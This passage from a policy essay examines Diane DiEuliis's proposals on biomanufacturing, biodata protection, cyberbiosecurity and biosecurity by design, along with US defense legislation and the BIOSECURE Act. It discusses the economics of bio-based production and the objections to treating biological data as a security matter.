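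The office is the closest match to her 2018 proposals, and having a senior official in charge could make it stronger than a group of experts. The law also addresses a smaller request she made in 2018, that the Pentagon consider biotechnology when it writes requirements for non-medical equipment. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the law ensures that military requirements allow bio-based products.

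The management office was not yet certain when DiEuliis commented on the House and Senate versions in October 2025. In July, only the Senate committee's bill had included it, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025). She was "excited", mainly because Congress had recognized biotechnology as a strategic capability and was requiring an office and a trained workforce to support it. She wanted the new strategy to change as results came in and to draw on the work of the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. She most regretted that the bills did not require an assessment of operational risks.

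Since then the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has made biomanufacturing one of its six critical technology areas. Its *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department’s Six CTAs* (2026) names Gary Vora, formerly the Navy's principal scientist for biotechnology, to lead the area. AZoM's *BioMADE Integration Accelerates Commercialization of Biobased Materials and Chemicals* (2026) reports that the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory joined BioMADE in October 2026. DiEuliis had wanted this kind of link between departments.

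Congress is now working on the defense authorization law for fiscal 2027. The House committee's version would create biotechnology prizes, which DiEuliis had suggested in 2018, and require yearly reports on supply-chain dependencies (NSCEB, *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense*, 2026). The Senate committee wants government auditors to determine whether military specifications put bio-based products at a disadvantage (NSCEB, *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense*, 2026), so the 2026 law evidently did not settle that problem. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

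An NDAA sets policy and authorizes programs, but separate spending laws provide the money. The fiscal year began on October 1, and in mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its defense spending bill. A company deciding whether to build a plant that will run for decades faces this uncertainty every year.

Policy has followed the 2021 plan least closely on White House leadership. President Biden issued an executive order on biomanufacturing in 2022, but in September 2026 NSCEB's chair, Senator Todd Young, was still asking for a White House biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*).

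### Whether the products can compete on cost

The 2021 article said that a biomanufacturing plant "requires little capital", runs at ambient temperature and pressure, uses far less energy than existing industrial plants, leaves much less waste and can switch between products. If all this were true of most products, companies would need little help from the government.

Later evidence on capital points the other way. The Maple Grove plant costs at least $132 million and is only for demonstration. The Federation of American Scientists describes high capital costs and low margins on bulk products, and estimates that biotechnology takes ten years or more to reach the market, compared with five or more for other technologies. The Department of War says on its *Biomanufacturing* page that American innovators have gone to foreign manufacturers for scale-up partly because they lack direct capital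 assistance. In June 2026, Representative Baird of Indiana proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* that Congress call proving that a process can scale the "biggest roadblock" to commercialization.

A fermentation plant may well cost less than a petrochemical complex, as the article implied, but the price of the product depends on capital cost per kilogram. If a $150 million fermentation plant makes 10,000 metric tons a year for ten years, its construction adds $1.50 to the cost of each kilogram. A petrochemical plant that costs ten times as much but makes 500,000 tons a year over the same period adds only 30 cents. Fermentation companies can't always solve this by building bigger vats, because large vats are hard to cool and to supply with oxygen.

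Biomanufacturing plants can switch products less easily than promised. A vat can hold many kinds of microbe, but the equipment that purifies the product often suits only a few products. One product may need distilling, while another may need filtering and drying.

By 2025 DiEuliis was much more cautious. The obstacles she named were low yields, costly feedstock, specialized equipment, competition from petroleum, slow approvals, missing standards and the difficulty of winning over a mass market. When yields are low, a company has to buy more sugar and use more vats for the same output, and it has to remove more water from each kilogram of product.

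Feedstock is the hardest of these costs to reduce, because chemistry limits how much product a microbe can make from sugar. Yeast can turn a kilogram of sugar into at most about half a kilogram of ethanol, and most of the rest becomes carbon dioxide. If a solvent had the same limit and sugar cost 40 cents a kilogram, as in the earlier invented example, each kilogram of solvent would require at least about 80 cents of sugar. It could not compete with a petroleum version that sold for 70 cents a kilogram unless sugar became cheaper or buyers had a reason to pay more.

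There are reasonable replies. Emanuel and colleagues admitted that some processes are not cost-effective and asked for an analysis of each industry before any transition. New industries often become cheaper with experience, and DiEuliis expects defense spending on fermentation and standards to make the whole field more reliable and less expensive. The Federation of American Scientists notes that NASA and the Air Force bought early semiconductors before they needed them. But those chips could do things older components could not, an advantage that a fermented solvent lacks if it does the same job as the petroleum version. Experience also won't remove the limit on yield.

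This gives weight to her warning about a "hype cycle", in which "not everything that we imagine will (or maybe should) come true". She doesn't fully answer her own question of which problems biology solves best, but the costs suggest part of an answer. Paying an extra $10 per kilogram for 100 metric tons of a munitions chemical would cost $1 million a year, a modest price for ending dependence on a single foreign supplier, whereas an extra $1 per kilogram for a billion kilograms of jet fuel would cost $1 billion.

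Fuel made near the front might justify a higher price, since convoys are dangerous and expensive. But a microbe needs more than a kilogram of sugar to make a kilogram of fuel, so unless the unit could use local crops or waste, trucks would have to carry more weight in sugar than they now carry in fuel. The Pentagon's 2024 planning grants covered both rocket propellant and jet fuel, and by this reasoning the propellant is more promising.

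## Her proposals for protecting biological data and biotechnology

Engineers at a fermentation plant need genetic sequences to design a microbe, trial records to improve it, and sensor readings to control each batch. DiEuliis argues that a country building up biomanufacturing also has to protect this information. She began in 2018 with the risks to data and later proposed a general method for judging new biotechnology.

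### Why biodata is worth guarding

In *Biodata Risks and Synthetic Biology*, DiEuliis, Lutes and Giordano (2018) used "biodata" to mean the genetic code and the information attached to it, such as which proteins a gene encodes and what those proteins do. They described three kinds of risk, involving pathogens, manufacturing and personal privacy, and thought each might need its own solution.

Stealing biodata and corrupting it do different kinds of damage. A rival who copies a company's strain design leaves the original intact but can skip years of trials, so the company and its country lose their lead. Someone who alters a sequence or a test result could cause engineers to build the wrong organism or a factory to ship a bad batch. In her 2025 interview, DiEuliis said that the global competition to make high-value products "critically relies" on biodata.

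The argument about losing a lead applies mainly to private data, such as strain designs and production records, because nobody can steal a sequence that anyone may download. Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (2026) report in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* that scientists have been under pressure to put their data in public databases such as GenBank, and that China regularly imports data from American repositories. For public databases, tampering is a bigger worry than theft.

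Those who share her view can reply that the openness is mostly on the American side. Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, recounts that China declared biomedical data a national strategic resource in 2016 and now requires ministry-level approval to collect, store or share genetic material and information. American counterintelligence officials complained in 2021 that Chinese companies benefit from US health data while American companies can't get the Chinese equivalent.

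Data about people could also be misused. DiEuliis and Giordano (2024), in *Safely balancing a double-edged blade*, feared that someone could falsify records to make a person appear to have a disease, and that the person might then lose a job or insurance. They also feared that knowledge of inherited weaknesses could help someone design agents to harm particular people or groups. They conceded that misuse of biodata had not yet hurt people "on an appreciable scale", and noted that many diseases involve many genes, so genetic information often doesn't help doctors choose a treatment. This limited knowledge should also hinder an attacker, although DiEuliis and Giordano think an attacker could manage with less precision than a doctor.

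Ordinary privacy breaches are much better documented. Fouad reports that hackers obtained ancestry data on about 7 million customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe and offered some of it for sale. According to DiEuliis and Giordano, the main US rules on health privacy and human research don't explicitly require encryption of genomic data collected in research, and they don't apply abroad. Removing names also protects people less than it used to, because software can match genetic, facial and behavioral data to a person.

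DiEuliis and Giordano add that sequencing wastewater and air filters picks up human DNA along with microbes. This complicates DiEuliis's 2023 case for using such monitoring to detect new pathogens, because it would also collect human genetic data that another of her proposals is meant to protect.

### Cyberbiosecurity

*Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise* (Murch and DiEuliis, 2019) introduced a collection of papers meant to establish cyberbiosecurity as a discipline. The field covers spying, intrusion and sabotage wherever the life sciences depend on computers, automated equipment and supply chains. Murch and DiEuliis wanted to bring together biologists and cybersecurity specialists, who had mostly worked separately.

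A hypothetical attack shows how cyberbiosecurity differs from older kinds of security. An intruder breaks into the network of a plant that makes a vaccine ingredient and alters the temperature readings, so the control software overheats the vat. The cells make a defective product, but the records look normal. An ordinary cybersecurity team could expel the intruder and restore the software without realizing that the batch was ruined. Pathogen controls, such as locks, permits and inventories, would not help either, because the plant holds no dangerous microbe. A cyberbiosecurity plan would protect the network and also require testing a sample from each batch on an instrument that isn't connected to it.

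In the best-known real case, the NotPetya malware disrupted manufacturing at the drug company Merck in 2017, at an estimated cost of $670 million, and contributed to shortages of the Gardasil vaccine. But NotPetya spread automatically and wasn't aimed at Merck, and nobody tampered with the biology. Good ordinary cybersecurity might have prevented the disruption.

*Cyber-biological convergence*, a review, reports that in 2020 DiEuliis proposed registries that would track genetic designs by digital signatures, limits built into design software, and machine-learning tools to screen DNA. In 2024 she and Giordano added more routine measures: they wanted health organizations to improve their basic security habits and join the center through which the sector shares warnings and good practice. They also welcomed the government standards agency's free tools for protecting genomic data. The routine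 measures are cheap and would help against the attacks that already happen. Registries and built-in limits are more ambitious and would work only if most designers used them.

### Biosecurity by design

Governments have traditionally tried to keep dangerous microbes away from people who might misuse them. DiEuliis and Giordano (2021) summed up this approach as "gates, guns, and guards" in *“Designer Biology” and the Need for Biosecurity-by-Design*. It relies on lists of pathogens and toxins, which work less well once people can modify organisms or build viruses from synthetic DNA, since a new organism may not be on any list.

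In *Perspective*, DiEuliis (2022) proposed "biosecurity by design", in which developers would assess each project's risks and benefits early on, then adopt safeguards for the specific risks they found. A scientist planning a risky experiment on a pathogen would first ask whether a harmless microbe or a computer simulation could answer the same question. Developers of a chestnut tree engineered to resist blight would consider whether it could become invasive or harm other species. Developers of an engineered probiotic would consider what happens when the microbes leave the gut and enter the environment.

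In *Bolstering Biosecurity Amid the Biotechnology Revolution* (2024), DiEuliis also argued for change because many new biotechnology products belong to sectors other than health and agriculture, and some of the people engineering organisms have no traditional training in biology. Official definitions of biosecurity support her argument. According to CSIS's *When Biosecurity Is the Mission, the Bioeconomy Must Become Government’s Strategic Partner*, the health department defines biosecurity as protecting biological agents from theft, loss or misuse, while the Defense Department mainly uses the term for the safe handling of pathogens in its own laboratories. A company that engineers microbes to make cement may handle no dangerous pathogens, so neither definition covers much of what could go wrong there.

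DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024), in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, tested this concern on the National Academies' 2018 risk framework. Its users consider how usable a technology is, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what others could do to prevent or limit the harm. DiEuliis and her coauthors judged the framework probably sufficient for conventional biological agents. They found that engineered building materials posed little risk of misuse, but that theft of the designs could still hurt the economy, which the framework wasn't made to assess. They also complained that few frameworks weigh benefits against risks.

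The 2024 paper is more cautious than some of DiEuliis's later statements. It suggests that turning engineered gut microbes into a weapon could still be hard, because most microbiome treatments last two weeks at best and need high, consistent doses. In 2025 DiEuliis said that engineered microbiomes could "readily" make "precision maladies" possible. She didn't say what had changed, and the earlier analysis is more convincing.

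Biosecurity by design works better as a diagnosis of the problem than as a system of regulation. A list is crude, but a company can tell whether it applies. For case-by-case assessment, the 2022 paper doesn't specify who should judge a commercial product or how much risk is too much. The developer will often be the first to assess a product, and has an interest in going ahead. Developers may also overlook misuse, which few industry leaders raised in the interviews by Attal-Juncqua and colleagues.

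Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. In *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) called for outside monitoring of each such project, an international registry and a global oversight body.

### What an adversary could do with a deployed product

In 2025 DiEuliis wanted the Pentagon to assess the operational risks of biological products as well as their ethics and environmental effects. Operational risks include weaknesses that an enemy could exploit once troops were using a product. Her example was a biological sensor that creates a signature an adversary could use to detect or defeat it. If a sensor contained microbes that glow near explosives, for instance, the glow might also show the enemy where a patrol was searching, or the enemy might learn to set off false alarms.

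This is one of her most practical proposals. The Pentagon could add such questions to its pre-purchase tests at little cost and without restricting research. Doing so would also help temper enthusiasm for replacing conventional materials, because a biological version could match the original in a laboratory and still fail against an opponent who had studied it.

### AI and wider access to the tools

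DiEuliis called AI "a game-changer" because it puts biological tools in the hands of more people. She has in mind language models that explain biology, but also protein-design programs that can propose new molecules and automated "cloud laboratories" that can carry out experiments ordered over the internet. Together they reduce the expertise and equipment a user needs. She also worries that people will make biological entities unlike anything in nature, with properties that nobody fully understands.

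The evidence she and Giordano cited in early 2024 was mixed. Researchers had shown that an algorithm for discovering drugs could also identify possible chemical weapons. DiEuliis had pointed out in 2022 that they showed this only after the tool was in use, which is a good argument for assessing such tools before release. Other studies had found that AI gave users information faster, but not significantly more than they could find online. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they offer little reassurance about current models.

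The same tools can help defenders, since a newly designed protein that binds to a virus may be useful in a test or treatment. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, a 2026 paper, says that AI makes on-demand vaccines, tests and treatments possible but may also let more people design dangerous agents. This fits DiEuliis's premise that mastery is the best defense, provided defenders can manufacture and distribute their products in time.

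### How current policy compares

NSCEB, Congress's biotechnology commission, shares her view of biodata and puts it more strongly. Holko and colleagues quote its 2025 report, in which the commission predicts that the country with the most complete, accurate and secure biological data will lead.

On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress that includes leaders and members of the commission announced two bills to protect biotechnology infrastructure and data. US officials recognize 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Biotechnology is not one of them because it cuts across several. The bills would not create a seventeenth sector, according to Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*. One bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to plan for protecting biotechnology and biomanufacturing as critical infrastructure, and to identify and consult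 the main organizations. The other would extend that protection to systems that handle genetic sequences and sensitive biometric data. It would also have CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, run joint exercises with the field and hire staff for biometric data security.

The bills reflect a concern similar to one in the 2019 editorial, in which Murch and DiEuliis wrote that advances in synthetic biology might produce new components of critical infrastructure whose cybersecurity would need to be assessed, though they did not propose a designation for the sector. Better defenses are needed, since the biotechnology company Amgen and the medical-device maker Boston Scientific both disclosed cyberattacks in the two months before the announcement. But better network security would not help determine whether an engineered tree is invasive, so the bills would cover only part of what DiEuliis means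 by biosecurity.

The BIOSECURE Act bars federal agencies from buying from any business that the government lists as a "biotechnology company of concern", and from hiring contractors that use that business's equipment. The White House budget office has wide discretion over which companies to list. Elly Rostoum writes for the think tank CEPA that the law grew out of concern about the rise of Chinese companies such as the sequencing firm BGI, and that companies will have to examine how their suppliers store and transmit biological data.

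The law closes one route by which data could reach a foreign government but leaves others open. Hackers can still break in, and DiEuliis and Giordano note that consumer genetic tests are cheap partly because companies can sell customers' data, often without customers realizing it. The law is also in slight tension with DiEuliis's 2022 paper, which lists trade barriers and international data constraints, along with theft and espionage, among the risks to biotechnology products.

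### Objections to tighter protection

Measures meant to protect biological research can also slow it. Rostoum warns that governments that treat biological data as strategic property may require companies to store it domestically and may adopt conflicting standards, leading researchers to duplicate one another's work. Fouad points to COVID-19, when scientists around the world could start on tests and vaccines because others had posted the virus's genetic sequences online. Even then, more than a third of 62 countries that reported how many sequences they had produced had put less than half of them in public databases. Fouad expects a national-security approach to give governments another excuse to withhold data. Researchers in poorer countries could lose the most, because a few rich countries host most of the databases.

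Fouad also objects to cyberbiosecurity itself, which she sees as extending security control over biological information. Theft of inventions, ransom demands and privacy breaches affect every industry, and banks manage without a separate field of "cyber-finance security". The threats specific to biology were mostly hypothetical when Fouad wrote, and she knew of no reported attack on the open databases the field worries about. She fears that talk of catastrophe will bring military and intelligence agencies into the management of scientific data and draw attention away from everyday breaches. She would treat biological information as a global common good, with scientists leading its protection and industries adopting standards suited to their own risks.

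Fouad says the field gives privacy too little attention, but DiEuliis and her co-authors made it one of their three categories of risk in 2018. DiEuliis and Giordano want stronger protection for human genetic data in particular, which is consistent with Fouad's call for rules that distinguish between types of data. DiEuliis wrote in 2022 that the most effective biosecurity policies "do not stifle innovation". In 2025 she and Giordano opposed an outright ban on gain-of-function research, arguing that a ban would hold back science at home while other countries carried on.

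Her answer is weaker on the national framing. In 2024 she and Giordano hoped for international standards like those proposed for financial data, but she also describes biodata as the basis of a race between countries, a framing that Fouad thinks discourages sharing. Her general statements about balance also don't specify how much openness to give up for a given gain in security.

Holko and colleagues propose a more concrete compromise. An approved researcher would send a program to run on a sensitive dataset inside a secure system instead of downloading it, so the data would never leave. The level of access would depend on the data. They admit that such a system would need constant auditing, that vetting could become a bottleneck, and that large collections of data attract hackers. Vetting could also bring back the inequality that worries Fouad if foreign scientists struggled to get approval.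 A recent National Academies workshop series on protecting biological data while promoting its sharing included scientists from India, Peru, Mexico and Argentina, whose colleagues would need access under any such system.
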